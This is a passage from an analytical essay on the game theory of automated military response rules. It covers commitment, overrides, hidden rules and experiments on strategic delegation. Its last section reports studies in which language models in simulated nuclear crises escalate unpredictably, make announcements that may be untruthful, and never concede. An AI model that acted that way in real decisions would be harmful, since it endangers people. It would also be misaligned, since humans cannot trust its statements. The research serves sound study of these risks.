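A state with a locked rule never concedes, so the longer a state holds out, the more likely it is that its rule is locked. If each state had a 10% chance of having a locked rule at the start, then after about 23 months any state that could concede would have done so. If both are still holding out, both rules are locked and the conflict never ends. The chance of this is 10% × 10%, or 1%.

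In equilibrium, the two states must reach this point at the same time. Suppose that state 1 would get there first. Once state 2 became certain that state 1's rule was locked, it would concede immediately if it could. State 1 would foresee this and stop conceding shortly beforehand, but that would leave state 2 with no reason to wait. The equilibrium avoids this problem because state 2 concedes at the very start with some probability. If it doesn't, state 1 has more reason to think that state 2's rule is locked, and the two states then reach the point together.

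The table gives the payoffs when both states demand 0.6, for a state whose rule turns out to allow a concession.

| Chance that the rule is locked | Concession at the start | State 1's payoff | State 2's payoff | Chance of endless conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% for both | None | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1% |
| 20% for state 1, 10% for state 2 | State 2, half the time | 0.50 | 0.40 | 2% |
| 20% for both | None | 0.40 | 0.40 | 4% |

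State 1 gains by making its rule harder to override. State 2 doesn't lose, because it was already getting only the payoff from conceding, but it has the same reason to make its own rule harder to override. When both have done so, each gets 0.40 again and endless conflict is four times as likely.

The floor doesn't protect a state whose rule really is locked. That state can't leave when its rival is locked too, so on average it gets slightly less than 0.40, about 0.39 if both chances are 10% and 0.36 if both are 20%. These figures understate the danger in a real crisis because the model values endless disagreement at 0, and two locked machines with weapons could produce an outcome much worse than a failure to agree.

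In the first row, each state gets 0.1 less than it would from an immediate even split, but that assumes both demand 0.6. A state can do better by demanding less. Suppose that both rules have a 10% chance of being locked, and state 1 demands 0.5 while state 2 still demands 0.6. By Levin's formulas, state 2 is now the weaker side and concedes at the start 37% of the time. State 1 gets 0.44, more than the 0.40 it would get by also demanding 0.6. If both demand 0.5, they agree at once, and neither would gain by demanding more, because it would still get only the 0.5 that its rival's demand leaves.

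This calculation assumes that a state's demand doesn't affect the chance that its rule is locked. Similarly, in Kambe's *Bargaining with imperfect commitment* (1999), players sometimes become unable to change a demand they have already made. If this is unlikely, agreement may be immediate. Abreu and Gul similarly find that as the chance of inflexible types goes to zero, delay disappears and, if there are many possible demands, the more patient side gets the larger share.

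In Ellingsen and Miettinen's 2008 model, by contrast, nothing held demands down. Here, demands are held down because a state that gives way must accept its rival's demand, and a greedier state is more likely to give way at the start. But the reassuring results are for rules that are unlikely to be locked, and a state that automates to look unbending is trying to make locking more likely.

### Commitments that wear off

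Some rules bind only for a time, perhaps until a new government revises them. In *Tough negotiations*, Ellingsen and Miettinen (2014) model negotiators whose commitments lapse at random and who can then make new ones. In Ariel Rubinstein's standard 1982 model, which has no commitments, negotiators who know each other's preferences agree at once. With commitments, Ellingsen and Miettinen find a war of attrition in which both sides begin by committing to incompatible offers and agree only when one commitment lapses.

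The next example is simplified and uses invented numbers. As before, a settlement loses about 5% of its value with each month of delay. Suppose each state's commitment lapses at a rate of 10% a month. On average, the first lapse then comes after 5 months, and the delay reduces the settlement to 80% of its original value. Each state is equally likely to lapse first, so each expects 0.4 of the original value, instead of the 0.5 it would get from an immediate even split.

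A state whose commitment has lapsed can accept what its rival's demand leaves or commit again and wait. Waiting is worth 0.4, so it will accept 0.4, and its rival can demand 0.6. The choice of whether to commit looks like this:

| | B doesn't commit | B commits |
|---|---|---|
| **A doesn't commit** | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.4, 0.6 |
| **A commits** | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.4 |

If B doesn't commit, A gains by committing. If B does commit, A gets 0.4 either way. A therefore never does worse by committing, whatever B does, but when both commit, both lose 0.1.

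In the war of attrition over the shoal, each state expected 0 before automating. Here each expected half of the surplus, which is above the floor of 0.4 that a state gets by accepting its rival's demand. When both states commit, their expected payoffs fall to that floor. If commitments lapsed at 50% a month instead, each state would expect 0.476 and could demand only 0.524. This agrees with Ellingsen and Miettinen's finding that terms become more equal when commitments decay faster.

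Mutual loss isn't the only possible outcome, however. In *Commitment in Dynamic Bargaining*, a seminar abstract on the same kind of model, Miettinen (2009) reports that with no time limit there is a single, unequal agreement, which the negotiators can reach with or without delay. The delay occurs in a stationary equilibrium, where their behaviour depends only on the present situation. In the example, agreement without delay would give one state 0.6 at once and the other 0.4. The first would gain 0.1 from the possibility of committing, and only the second would lose. Miettinen also reports that with a time limit, agreement is always delayed and may never come, though it becomes more likely as the limit is extended.

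### When the same rules allow many outcomes

In the war of attrition, whether a tough rule is a mistake also depends on which equilibrium the states play. The machine that valued the shoal at 15 lost 2 because it withdrew sooner than the one that valued it at 10. Myatt (2005), in *Instant Exit from the Asymmetric War of Attrition*, calls this pattern "quirky" and notes that Kornhauser, Rubinstein and Wilson had suggested in 1989 that the weaker player should concede immediately instead.

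If B's machine did that, A's tough rule would bring it 10 instead of −2. The table would become a game of chicken:

| | B's machine uses 10 | B's machine uses 15 |
|---|---|---|
| **A's machine uses 10** | 0, 0 | 0, 10 |
| **A's machine uses 15** | 10, 0 | −2.5, −2.5 |

In one equilibrium of this game, each state publishes the tough rule 80% of the time. Both states then have tough rules 64% of the time and lose 2.5 each, but gains from the times when only one state has a tough rule offset these losses, so each state gets 0 on average. The tough rule can therefore be a blunder or a winning move, depending on how the machines play, but neither table has an equilibrium in which a state's average payoff is below 0.

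So far each state has known what the shoal is worth to the other. If each knows only its own stake, both can expect more than the floor at the outset. Nalebuff and Riley credit Bishop and Cannings with showing in 1978 that two contestants whose private stakes are drawn from the same distribution have an equilibrium in which both expect to gain. A state with a low stake leaves early, so the standoff is less wasteful.

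But Nalebuff and Riley prove that there is also a continuum of equilibria in which one side is more aggressive than the other. These equilibria require only that the two sides differ in some visible way, which needn't affect the stakes or the costs. In one of their examples, birds of two colours come to specialise in different parts of the trees.

Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero (2026), in *Multiplicity of Equilibria in the War of Attrition with Two-Sided Asymmetric Information*, classify these equilibria by the way the stakes are distributed. In some cases, what remains undetermined is how aggressive one side is compared with the other. In other cases, it is how likely one side is to concede at the start. One of their examples is an exponential distribution, in which small stakes are common and large ones rare. If the average stake is 10 and each day costs 1, state 1 with a stake of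 θ holds out for

γθ²/20 days

and state 2 with the same stake holds out for θ²/(20γ) days. Any positive γ gives an equilibrium. If γ is 1, both states with a stake of 10 would hold out for 5 days, and each state expects 5 on average. If γ is 1/3, state 1 would hold out for 1.7 days and state 2 for 15, and their expected payoffs are 2.5 and 7.5. The two states' interests and information are the same in both cases, so these can't tell an analyst which equilibrium to expect.

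Suppose each state can publish an automated rule that multiplies its true stake, whatever that turns out to be, by 1.5. If both do so and play the symmetric equilibrium, standoffs last 1.5 times as long and each state's expected payoff falls from 5 to 3.75. Whether a state would want to publish such a rule depends on what would happen if it alone did so.

Myatt's paper offers one answer. He makes a small change to the game that leaves it with a single equilibrium, such as a very long time limit after which chance decides who gets the prize. He then asks what happens as the change becomes negligible. The side that appears weaker beforehand almost always leaves at once, even if its actual stake is the higher one. If A alone multiplied its stakes by 1.5, it would appear stronger, so B would almost always leave immediately. Combining Myatt's result with the exponential example gives these approximate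 payoffs:

| | B uses its true stake | B multiplies by 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses its true stake** | 5, 5 | 0, 10 |
| **A multiplies by 1.5** | 10, 0 | 3.75, 3.75 |

The delegation stage is a prisoner's dilemma, so a war of attrition can produce the mutual loss if the stakes are private and the state that looks stronger wins at once. If larger multiples were allowed, each state would want to choose a slightly higher one than its rival. At a multiple of 3, both would expect a payoff of 0, which is again the floor.

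The weak point in this argument is the claim that a state gains by toughening alone. Myatt finds that the weaker side leaves instantly only if the change to the game is very small. With a larger change, the weaker side leaves quickly but not instantly, and if the two sides are nearly equal, they fight. If the states instead followed a convention, such as that the one nearer the shoal always holds out, a multiple of 1.5 might not change who leaves.

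It is also unclear how reliably small changes of this kind leave a single equilibrium. According to Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero's abstract, two common ones do so only if stakes have an upper limit, but according to a note in the paper's appendix, they do so for every distribution. The note does not affect the finding that the unchanged game has many equilibria.

One of these changes is to allow a small chance that a side will never give in. Nalebuff and Riley use the example of an enraged animal that will fight to the death, and show that this possibility leaves only one equilibrium when stakes have an upper limit. That equilibrium is symmetric if the two sides' stakes are drawn in the same way. Automated rules that occasionally can't be overridden would have a similar effect on two rival states. If a convention had favoured one of them, that state would lose its advantage and the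 other would gain, even if neither had made its rule tougher.

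## How far does the result depend on the model's assumptions?

In the pressure example, two tough rules left each state with 0.080 instead of 0.111. That calculation assumes that every rule reacts to the rival, that nothing about the crisis is uncertain, that only two states take part, that each can read the other's rule, and that nobody can cancel a rule after publishing it.

### Rules that ignore the rival

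Suppose state 2 programs its machine to press at 1/3 whatever happens. State 1 can't push this machine back, so toughness gains it nothing, and its best response is to press at 1/3 too. If state 1 also fixes its machine at 1/3, state 2 has no reason to change. Each state then gets 0.111, the same as if neither had automated.

Fershtman and Judd raise this problem with their own model. If owners could order a manager to produce a set quantity, and everyone knew demand in advance, the ordinary outcome without sales bonuses would also be an equilibrium. The tough rules remain an equilibrium too, because if state 2 has a toughness of 1/5, state 1 can do no better than 0.080, which it gets from either the same toughness or a fixed pressure of 2/5.

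The pressure example also has a one-sided equilibrium, in which state 1 fixes its pressure at 1/2 and state 2 uses a mirror rule. Neither state can do better by changing only its own choice.

| State 1's rule | State 2's rule | Chance of war | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 1/3 | Fixed at 1/3 | 67% | 0.111, 0.111 |
| Fixed at 1/2 | Mirror rule | 75% | 0.125, 0.0625 |
| t = 1/5 | t = 1/5 | 80% | 0.080, 0.080 |

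Fershtman and Judd expect owners who face this choice to see that fixed quantities suit them both, and so to choose them. That is a reasonable guess when the only alternative is the last row, but it is less convincing for two states that each hope to be state 1 in the middle row. When firms compete on price, both gain from delegating, so the argument favours delegation, and Fershtman and Judd think their theory may be more relevant to such firms.

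They defend the quantity result by adding uncertainty. An owner who doesn't know future demand wants a manager who can respond to it, and a fixed quantity prevents that. To see the effect in a crisis, suppose the chance of avoiding war is s − x_1 − x_2, where s is 1 in calm conditions and 0.6 in tense ones, perhaps because of bad weather or nervous crews. The two conditions are equally likely, and only the machines will detect which has occurred.

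If both states fix their pressure at the best single number, 0.267, each gets 0.071 on average. A state that switches to a mirror rule presses at 0.367 when conditions are calm and 0.167 when they are tense, and gets 0.081, so neither state would keep its fixed rule. But once a machine reacts to conditions and to its rival, the rival can use a tougher rule to push it back. Both states end up with a toughness of 0.16 and a payoff of 0.056, whereas each would get 0.076 if both had mirror rules.

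This defence works better for managers than for software. Fershtman and Judd's owners see only profits and sales, so they can't tell a manager to follow demand and ignore the competitor. A programmer can write a rule that presses at a third of s and ignores the rival. If both states publish that rule, each gets 0.076 and neither gains by changing. Uncertainty prevents this only when programmers can't list the relevant conditions beforehand, or when a machine has to infer them from what the rival does. Both seem likely in a real crisis.

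### Uncertain costs

Fershtman and Judd also let production costs vary. Let μ be the average cost of a unit, v the standard deviation of costs divided by that average, and r the correlation between the two firms' costs. The weight that each owner puts on profit is then

α = (6(1 + v²) − a/μ) / (5 + (4 + r)v²)

where a is the highest price any customer would pay. If a is twice the average cost and costs are certain, α is 0.80. If v is 0.3, α rises to 0.85 when the firms' costs are independent and to 0.83 when they always move together. Uncertainty therefore brings the managers closer to pursuing profit, and correlation undoes part of that. The printed wording of the theorem has correlation working the other way, but the formula and the paper's abstract agree on this point.

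Uncertainty has this effect because the contract makes the manager ignore the same fraction of every cost. The push to sell more is therefore strongest when costs turn out high, which is when the owner least wants extra sales.

In a crisis, the uncertainty is about how costly pressure turns out to be on the day. A strike in one state's dockyards would raise only that state's costs, while a storm over the shoal would raise both sides' costs. Whether such shocks reduce the loss depends on how the programmers express toughness. If they make the software ignore a share of whatever pressure costs, such as a fifth, Fershtman and Judd's result carries over, and both states would choose somewhat milder rules. If they add a fixed bonus of t for each unit of pressure, as in the pressure example, the best t depends only on the average cost. For a given average, the loss from mutual toughness is then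 the same however much costs vary.

### More than two rivals

Fershtman and Judd prove that as the number of firms grows, each owner's contract approaches one that rewards only profit, because a firm in a crowded market would lose profit by doing anything else. A monopolist has no competitor to influence. Sales bonuses of this kind should therefore appear only in markets with a few firms.

The pressure example is less comforting when extended to any number of states. A state's best toughness, t, is its own pressure multiplied by how far its rivals together retreat for each unit of pressure it adds. With three states, the rivals retreat by two-thirds of a unit, up from half with two states, but each state presses less, so t is still 0.2. It falls only with four or more states.

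| States | Toughness, t | Chance of war, mirror rules | Chance of war, all toughen | Payoff, mirror rules | Payoff, all toughen | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | 67% | 80% | 0.111 | 0.080 | 28% |
| 3 | 0.20 | 75% | 90% | 0.063 | 0.030 | 52% |
| 10 | 0.09 | 91% | 99% | 0.008 | 0.001 | 88% |

So the distortion fades as the number of states grows, but it destroys a larger share of the payoff, because each state suffers from every other state's toughness. In points, the loss is slightly larger for three states than for two, and much smaller for ten, whose payoffs were already small. Few disputes have ten armed claimants, so the row for three states matters more than the limit with many states.

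### Rules the rival cannot see

If state 1 secretly gives its machine a toughness of 1/4, the machine presses at 0.458. State 2 still presses at 1/3, because it doesn't know about the rule and so can't back off. State 1 then gets 0.095 instead of 0.111.

Two tough rules also do not hold if both are secret. If state 1 expects state 2 to press at 2/5, its own best pressure is 0.3, which gives it 0.090 instead of 0.080. It would therefore soften its rule, and state 2, which can work this out, would do the same. The only pressures that neither state would want to change are 1/3 each, so the mutual loss disappears.

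Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, argued that hidden contracts leave a game's Nash equilibrium outcomes unchanged when everyone knows that some contract would fully align the agent with the principal. He added that this condition usually fails. A contract may then contain terms that exist only to motivate the agent or share risk with him, and those terms can make his commitment credible to rivals who never read the contract. An automated rule could similarly commit a state that had technical reasons to make the rule blunt. For instance, a rival might know that a short-range radar leaves no time for a graduated response, and back off without seeing any code.

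Even a small error in what the rival sees may remove the advantage. Bagwell (1995) found in *Commitment and observability in games* that a leader loses the benefit of moving first when the follower observes its choice with slight error. The same logic applies to two tough rules. If state 2 is certain that state 1 has chosen a toughness of 1/5, it will dismiss any other reading as a mistake and keep pressing at 2/5. State 1 can then soften its rule without penalty, so state 2's certainty was misplaced.

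According to *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, Bagwell's result depends on ruling out random choices. His game also has an equilibrium in which players randomise, and when the observation error is small, its outcome is close to the one with perfect observation. Huck and Müller (1998) tested the game on people in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*. They found no support for Bagwell's prediction among experienced players, but some support for the randomised equilibrium.

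Observation can also be accurate but costly. Morgan and Vardy (2013), in *The Fragility of Commitment*, found that in many standard games, if the follower must pay even a small cost to see the leader's choice, the payoffs are the same as if the follower could not see it. A follower who is already sure what the leader chose has no reason to pay to check. Inspecting another state's software would be expensive, which suggests that a published rule might influence a rival less than the pressure example implies.

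### Hidden rules when one side moves second

Those results mostly concern rivals who act at the same time or a leader who commits first, whereas a state that automates its response to an incursion acts after its rival has moved. Koçkesen and Ok (2002), in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, accept that Katz's result creates severe difficulties for models such as Fershtman and Judd's, but show that it is weaker when players move in sequence.

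In their example, a proposer has 6 dollars to split and can offer the responder either 1 or 5. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder acting for himself accepts 1 dollar, so the proposer offers 1. But suppose the responder can hire an agent for less than 4 dollars in total. The proposer sees that there is an agent, but not whether the contract pays the agent to refuse low offers or to accept anything. The proposer does at least as well by offering 5 dollars if he thinks there is at least an 80% chance that the agent is paid to refuse low offers.

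One kind of equilibrium has no agent, because the proposer would take any agent to be a weak one. In another, the responder hires a tough agent and the proposer offers 5. Koçkesen and Ok consider the first unreasonable, since nobody would pay for an agent who will do just what he would have done himself. The agent's presence is therefore evidence that the contract is tough. They prove that under a condition capturing this idea, a player always delegates if the following are true:

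- delegation is cheap enough;
- some Nash equilibrium of the original game would give the player more than he gets by playing himself;
- in that equilibrium, the other side responds sensibly at every point.

In a market where one firm sets its output first, the leader wouldn't delegate and the follower generally would.

A state could exploit this by visibly building an automatic response to incursions while keeping the code secret. But a rival can infer a tough contract from the use of an agent only if the agent has no other purpose. A state may automate just to react faster, and a rival who suspects this has less reason to assume that the rule is tough. The responder in the example also gains at the proposer's expense, so the example doesn't show both sides ending up worse off.

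The theory is less definite about who gains when both sides can sign hidden contracts. In Koçkesen and Ok's companion result for cases in which both delegate, the possible payoffs are those of the original game's Nash equilibria that give each side more than the lowest payoff its rival could force on it. Some of these may be better for both than playing in person, and others may be worse. Koçkesen later published the two-sided analysis as *Unobservable contracts as precommitments* (2007).

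Secrecy therefore does not reliably protect against mutual loss. It works in the pressure example because the states act simultaneously and the crisis has a single equilibrium. Fershtman and Kalai (1997) likewise found in *Unobserved Delegation* that unseen delegation can benefit the party that delegates, depending on the chance of being observed, on repetition, and on whether the agent receives incentives or direct instructions. An automated rule can be either, since t is an incentive and a fixed rule is an instruction.

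### A human who can cancel the rule

Suppose the rules are visible again, and state 1 publishes a toughness of 1/4 but its ministers can switch the machine off. As at the shoal, the rival can foresee that the ministers would press less hard on the day than the rule would, so it has no reason to retreat. If both states can cancel their rules freely, both press at 1/3 and the mutual loss disappears.

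Koçkesen and Ok draw the same conclusion for games played in sequence. If a principal and an agent with the same information can rewrite their contract at any time without cost, delegation cannot commit the principal to a course of action, whether or not the rival sees the contract.

The rules survive if overriding the machine would harm a government more than it would gain. In the pressure example, a state with toughness t gains t²/4 by overriding its machine at the last moment, when its rival can no longer adjust. That is 0.016 for a toughness of 1/4, and 0.010 when both states have chosen 1/5. In the latter case, if embarrassment or lost reputation would harm a government by more than 1% of what the crisis is worth, both states keep their rules and the resulting loss. With a loss from war of 0.5, the rules are tougher and the threshold is 4%. An override therefore helps only if it does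 the government almost no harm, although Tatur notes that people who break a commitment can often find an excuse that protects their reputation.

An override that works only some of the time weakens a rule without making it useless. Suppose state 2 has a mirror rule and knows that state 1's ministers will cancel half the time, but can't see whether they have. State 1's best fixed pressure is then 0.47, and it gets 0.118 on average, about halfway between 0.111 and 0.125. In chicken, attempts to commit that may fail created a different danger, that both sides could be bound at once.

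The person with the power to cancel also needs to know what is happening. Gerratana and Koçkesen (2009), in *Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts*, consider a responder who gets 3 by accepting a generous offer, 1 by accepting a mean one and 0 by refusing a mean one. She signs a contract with a third party who never sees the offer. She pays him a fee that is 1 lower if she refuses, so refusing a mean offer no longer leaves her worse off than accepting it.

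If the responder received a low offer, she and the third party would together gain 1 by cancelling the contract. But he can't tell whether the offer was low. He suspects that she received a generous one and just wants to pay him less, so he turns her down. Her threat to refuse a low offer therefore remains credible, and the proposer makes the generous offer. Renegotiation does remove the threat in another of the paper's examples, where the two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes.

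A cabinet that must approve any cancellation, but relies on others to tell it where the rival's ships are, is in a similar position to the third party. If it can't tell a real emergency from a commander's dislike of the rule, it may leave the rule running. The same would be true if software reacted faster than ministers could learn the facts.

*Competing Vertical Structures* (Caillaud, Jullien and Picard, 1995) comes closer to the case of two states, since both principals in its model act through agents with private information. Each principal announces a contract publicly and can then rewrite it in secret. According to Gerratana and Koçkesen's summary, whether the announcement still influences the rival depends on whether the actions are strategic substitutes or complements, and on whether each side's action helps or harms the other. Private information within each side can therefore preserve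 some of a rule's effect even when the rival knows that the state may have changed the rule.

Leaders have reasons to keep the power to cancel even though it weakens their threat. Locking in a tough rule gains a state at most 0.014 in the pressure example, and only while its rival doesn't do the same. The model also leaves out the risk that the rule may go off by accident or in a situation its programmers didn't foresee. Fershtman and Judd's owners avoid fixed quantities for much the same reason, because someone has to be able to respond to what the owner couldn't predict.

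A state would gain most by keeping an override and convincing its rival that it has none. If both states succeeded in this while announcing a toughness of 1/5, each would expect the other to press at 2/5 and would quietly cut its own pressure to 0.3. Each would get 0.120, more than if neither had automated, but only because each was wrong about the other. Because each state knows its rival has this motive, it has reason to doubt any claim that a rule is locked. Uncertainty about overrides may therefore weaken the incentive to toughen, but it could also lead a state to press hard because it believes its rival is bluffing about its machine.

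The table shows what happens to the mutual loss in the pressure example when each assumption fails. The last column is a judgement about military automation, on which there is little direct evidence.

| Assumption | Effect on the loss if it fails | Fit with military automation |
|---|---|---|
| Every rule reacts to the rival | The states can avoid the loss with fixed rules, but two tough rules remain an equilibrium | Good for responses to incursions, which have to depend on what the rival does |
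| Conditions are certain | Fixed rules become less attractive; the loss shrinks if the software ignores a fraction of costs, but not if it adds a fixed bonus | Poor, since programmers can't foresee every crisis |
| There are two rivals | Each state's toughness eventually falls, but the share of its payoff that it loses rises | Good for most confrontations, which involve few armed states |
| Each side can read the other's rule | The loss disappears if the states act at the same time; hidden rules may still matter if one responds to the other | Poor, since armed forces have reasons to hide their rules |
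| Nobody can cancel a rule | The loss disappears if cancelling is free and ministers are well informed; a small cost or poor information can preserve it | Uncertain, since leaders have reasons to keep an override and rivals can't easily check whether one exists |

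## What do experiments and real systems show?

No experiment appears to have let two players publish automated rules for a military crisis. Economists have run similar experiments in which students play the owners and managers of competing firms, and one of them uses almost the same numbers as the pressure example.

### Owners who could choose an aggressive manager

Huck, Müller and Normann (2004) recruited 72 students in Berlin for *Strategic delegation in experimental markets*. Each market had two firms, each with an owner and a manager. The price was 60 minus the two firms' total output, and production cost nothing. At the start of every "year", both owners chose a contract at the same time, and all four players then learned both choices. The neutral contract paid the manager according to profit. The aggressive contract added a bonus of 12 for each unit sold. Each manager then chose an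 output of 16, 20, 24 or 28. The market ran for 15 years.

Dividing these outputs by 60 gives the pressure example, and the bonus of 12 becomes a toughness of 0.2. The owners therefore faced the same choice between a mirror rule and that toughness, and in theory both should have chosen the aggressive contract.

In fact, they rarely chose it. The table shows the three groups of 24 students, with average outputs.

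| Group | Aggressive contract chosen | Each manager when both are neutral (predicted 20) | Neutral manager facing an aggressive one (predicted 16) | Aggressive manager facing a neutral one (predicted 28) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same rival throughout, four decisions a year | 17.8% | 18.7 | 23.0 | 24.3 |
| New rival each year, four decisions a year | 16.1% | 18.5 | 21.5 | 23.9 |
| New rival each year, one decision a year | 26.7% | 21.1 | 20.6 | 26.3 |

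The bonus is worthwhile only if the neutral manager cuts output in response. With one decision a year, neutral managers cut output only slightly, from 21.1 to 20.6. In the other two groups, neutral managers produced more when they faced an aggressive rival.

Aggression therefore reduced an owner's earnings. In the group with a permanent rival, an owner who chose the aggressive contract against a neutral owner earned 293 on average, while two neutral owners earned about 420 each, judging by their managers' output. According to the theory, the aggressive owner should have earned 448 and the two neutral owners 400 each. Owners seem to have learned this, since in the group with a new rival each year and four decisions, nobody chose the aggressive contract in the last five years.

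Huck and colleagues attribute the managers' behaviour to a dislike of earning less than the rival. A neutral manager facing an aggressive one should have produced less, but instead punished him, even though this reduced his own pay. Part of the rise in output may have occurred because an aggressive contract ended a tacit agreement to limit production. When both contracts were neutral, managers in the first two groups were producing less than the equilibrium amount.

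Whether this matters in a crisis depends on who responds to the tough rule. Ministers or admirals might resent a rival's published rule, as the students did, and send more ships. Software with a mirror rule has no resentment and would back off according to the formula. *Strategic delegation in an experimental mixed duopoly* (Du, Ye and Heywood, 2013) provides some evidence for this difference. In its markets, one owner sought profit and the other sought the welfare of everyone in the market. Both owners put the predicted weight on sales only if the manager was a robot or if they had played with a robot manager before a human one.

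If the same is true of states, a state may gain little from a tough rule against a rival whose officials still make the decisions, and more against one that has automated. The first state to automate would then have less reason to toughen its rule than the model implies. Once both had automated, each would have more reason to do so, which would leave both worse off. This is an inference from two small experiments about firms.

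### Owners who could choose any degree of aggression

A later experiment gave owners more freedom and came closer to the theory. In *Delegation with strategic complements and substitutes*, Potters and Yang (2019) had 180 participants at Tilburg University play principals and agents, with no mention of firms or markets. Each principal set a weight between 0 and 2 for her agent, and both weights were public. A weight of 1 gives the agent the same interests as his principal, as a mirror rule does. With a weight of 1.4, the agent's reward is 1.4 times his principal's payoff minus 0.4 times the rival principal's, so he gains by hurting the rival. With a weight below 1, he also gains when the rival does.

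Half the participants played a game of strategic substitutes and half played a game of strategic complements. Each session had 24 rounds, including three practice rounds at the start. Principals kept each weight for three rounds so that agents could get used to it.

| Game | Predicted weight | Average weight chosen | Predicted payoff with mirror rules | Predicted payoff with the best weights | Principals' actual payoff |
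|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | 1.4 | 1.38 | 73.5 | 67.2 | 64.5 |
| Complements | 0.6 | 1.19 | 44.4 | 67.2 | 44.6 |

In the game of substitutes, principals chose tough weights 74% of the time and earned on average 12% less than the payoff predicted with mirror rules. This is the clearest laboratory evidence of the mutual loss. However, the 12% is relative to a calculated payoff, because no group played without weights. The true loss may have been larger, since agents were slightly milder than predicted in the 28 cases where both principals chose a weight of 1.

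Principals' choices varied widely around the average of 1.38. The most common choice was 2, the toughest available, which made the agent care only about the gap between the two principals. When a principal raised her weight by one unit, the rival's agent reduced his action by only 0.11, compared with the reduction of about 0.36 that the game's formula gives near the predicted weights. Potters and Yang calculate that the equilibrium weight would have been 1.16 if principals had allowed for how agents really responded. The principals were therefore tougher than was profitable, which is one reason they earned even less than the predicted 67.2.

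Agents with neutral weights also punished aggressive rivals in this experiment, but not enough to make aggression a clearly losing choice. This could explain why these principals became tougher and the owners in Berlin did not.

The results for the game of complements fit the theory less well. It predicted that both principals would choose mild weights and gain from it, but they chose tough weights about 60% of the time and earned almost exactly what mirror rules would have earned them. The agents were already more cooperative than their instructions implied, so a principal had little reason to give milder instructions. Software would follow its instructions, so this explanation wouldn't apply to it, but that doesn't show that states would choose mild rules. The evidence that rivals choose tougher rules when this hurts them both is therefore stronger than the evidence that they choose milder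 ones when this helps them both. A journal version, *Delegation with strategic complements and substitutes* (2025), reports the same contrast.

Data from real firms show a similar pattern. According to Potters and Yang, a 2006 study by Kedia found that executives' pay depends more on sales, and less on profits, in industries where firms' actions are substitutes. A 2018 study by Bloomfield found that revenue-based pay becomes more common as such industries become more concentrated, but only after companies had to disclose how they paid their executives. This fits the claim that a tough contract is useful only if the rival can read it. These data aren't conclusive, because pay may affect competition as well as respond to it.

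### Delegates and commitments in bargaining

In Fershtman and Gneezy's *Strategic delegation* (2001), participants played the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers to split a sum and both sides get nothing if the responder refuses. They could send a delegate, but no pair of rivals chose how aggressive to make their agents, so the study addressed a different question from the other experiments and provides no direct evidence about the mutual loss.

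The experiment does bear on hidden rules. Responders who used a delegate under a contract that the proposer couldn't see got a smaller share, because proposers expected the delegate to accept tough offers. Koçkesen and Ok had argued the opposite, that a hidden agent should make a rival suspect a tough contract. Proposers got a larger share when they used a delegate, although a proposer moves first and gains no commitment from having one. The reason may be that a refusal would also have cost the delegate money, which made responders less willing to punish a low offer. Software loses nothing when a rival refuses, so a state couldn't count on this effect.

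Chlaß and Miettinen let bargainers bind themselves directly. In their experiment, two participants had 12 euros to divide. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. In the ordinary version, the responder privately set the lowest offer she would accept, and the proposer made an offer without knowing it. In a second version, the responder first published a minimum that she couldn't later lower. In a third, both sides published such minimums at the same time.

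A responder who can commit in advance should demand 10 euros and leave the proposer the 2 he could get anyway. Responders in the experiment committed to demanding about half, or slightly more. When both sides could commit, responders kept even closer to an equal split, and proposers also committed to half, though committing couldn't benefit them. By the late rounds, pairs realised almost 100% of the possible gains in both versions with commitments, while refusals still wasted money in the version without them.

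Chlaß and Miettinen think that reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity best explain this pattern. Information may also have played a part, since a proposer who can see the responder's minimum doesn't have to guess it. The result is encouraging for visible rules, but the commitments in this experiment always held. In Ellingsen and Miettinen's model, conflict was hard to avoid because commitments sometimes failed. Twelve euros also have an obvious fair split, while two governments that each regard a shoal as their own may not agree that half is fair.

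The experiment also didn't let anyone choose how binding a commitment would be. A 2024 experiment by Chen and colleagues, described by Chlaß and Miettinen, let responders choose both a minimum offer and a cost of backing down from it. Many chose a cost so low that backing down would still have been worthwhile, even though proposers conceded more to fully credible commitments. Information about whether the proposer had committed did not change what responders did. If governments behaved this way, they would build rules they could override and pay little attention to whether the rival's rule was locked.

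### AI models in simulated crises

An automated rule could be a short program with a published value of t, but a state might instead use a large language model, a system trained on text that can read a description of a situation and write a recommendation. In an early study of how such models behave in crises, Rivera and colleagues found in 2024 that most models escalated in wargames among invented nations, and did so suddenly and without a reliable pattern.

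Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran a tournament with three more recent models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each played the leader of a nuclear power in six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides chose at the same time from 30 options that ranged from total surrender to a full nuclear attack. Each side also announced what it intended to do, truthfully or not. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more escalatory one, and only that side knew it was an accident.

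Threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance. When both models had a reputation for doing what they announced, their credibility sped up the conflict instead of deterring it. No model gave way or withdrew, although some reduced their violence under pressure. Large nuclear attacks occurred, but rarely.

The tournament tests the crisis game but not the delegation stage, because the models chose move by move and no state picked their rules to influence a rival. Still, the models matched more often than they backed off, so by the earlier test a state facing such a machine would do better with a mild rule. The limit on how badly a state can do in chicken also holds only if the state is willing to concede, and these models never conceded, although they could.

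The models' toughness also depended on whether the game had a deadline. In games without a deadline, Claude Sonnet 4 won every match against the other models and GPT-5.2 won none. In games with a deadline, Claude Sonnet 4 won a third and GPT-5.2 won three quarters. These rates are rough because each model played only 12 matches. But a state that had tested GPT-5.2 only in crises without a deadline could easily have mistaken it for a mild agent, and so could its rival.

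*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) also found that models answered inconsistently. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis between states. Eight models from American and Chinese developers answered each version of each scenario five times, with the options reordered each time. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. The share of escalation answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the rate for three models.

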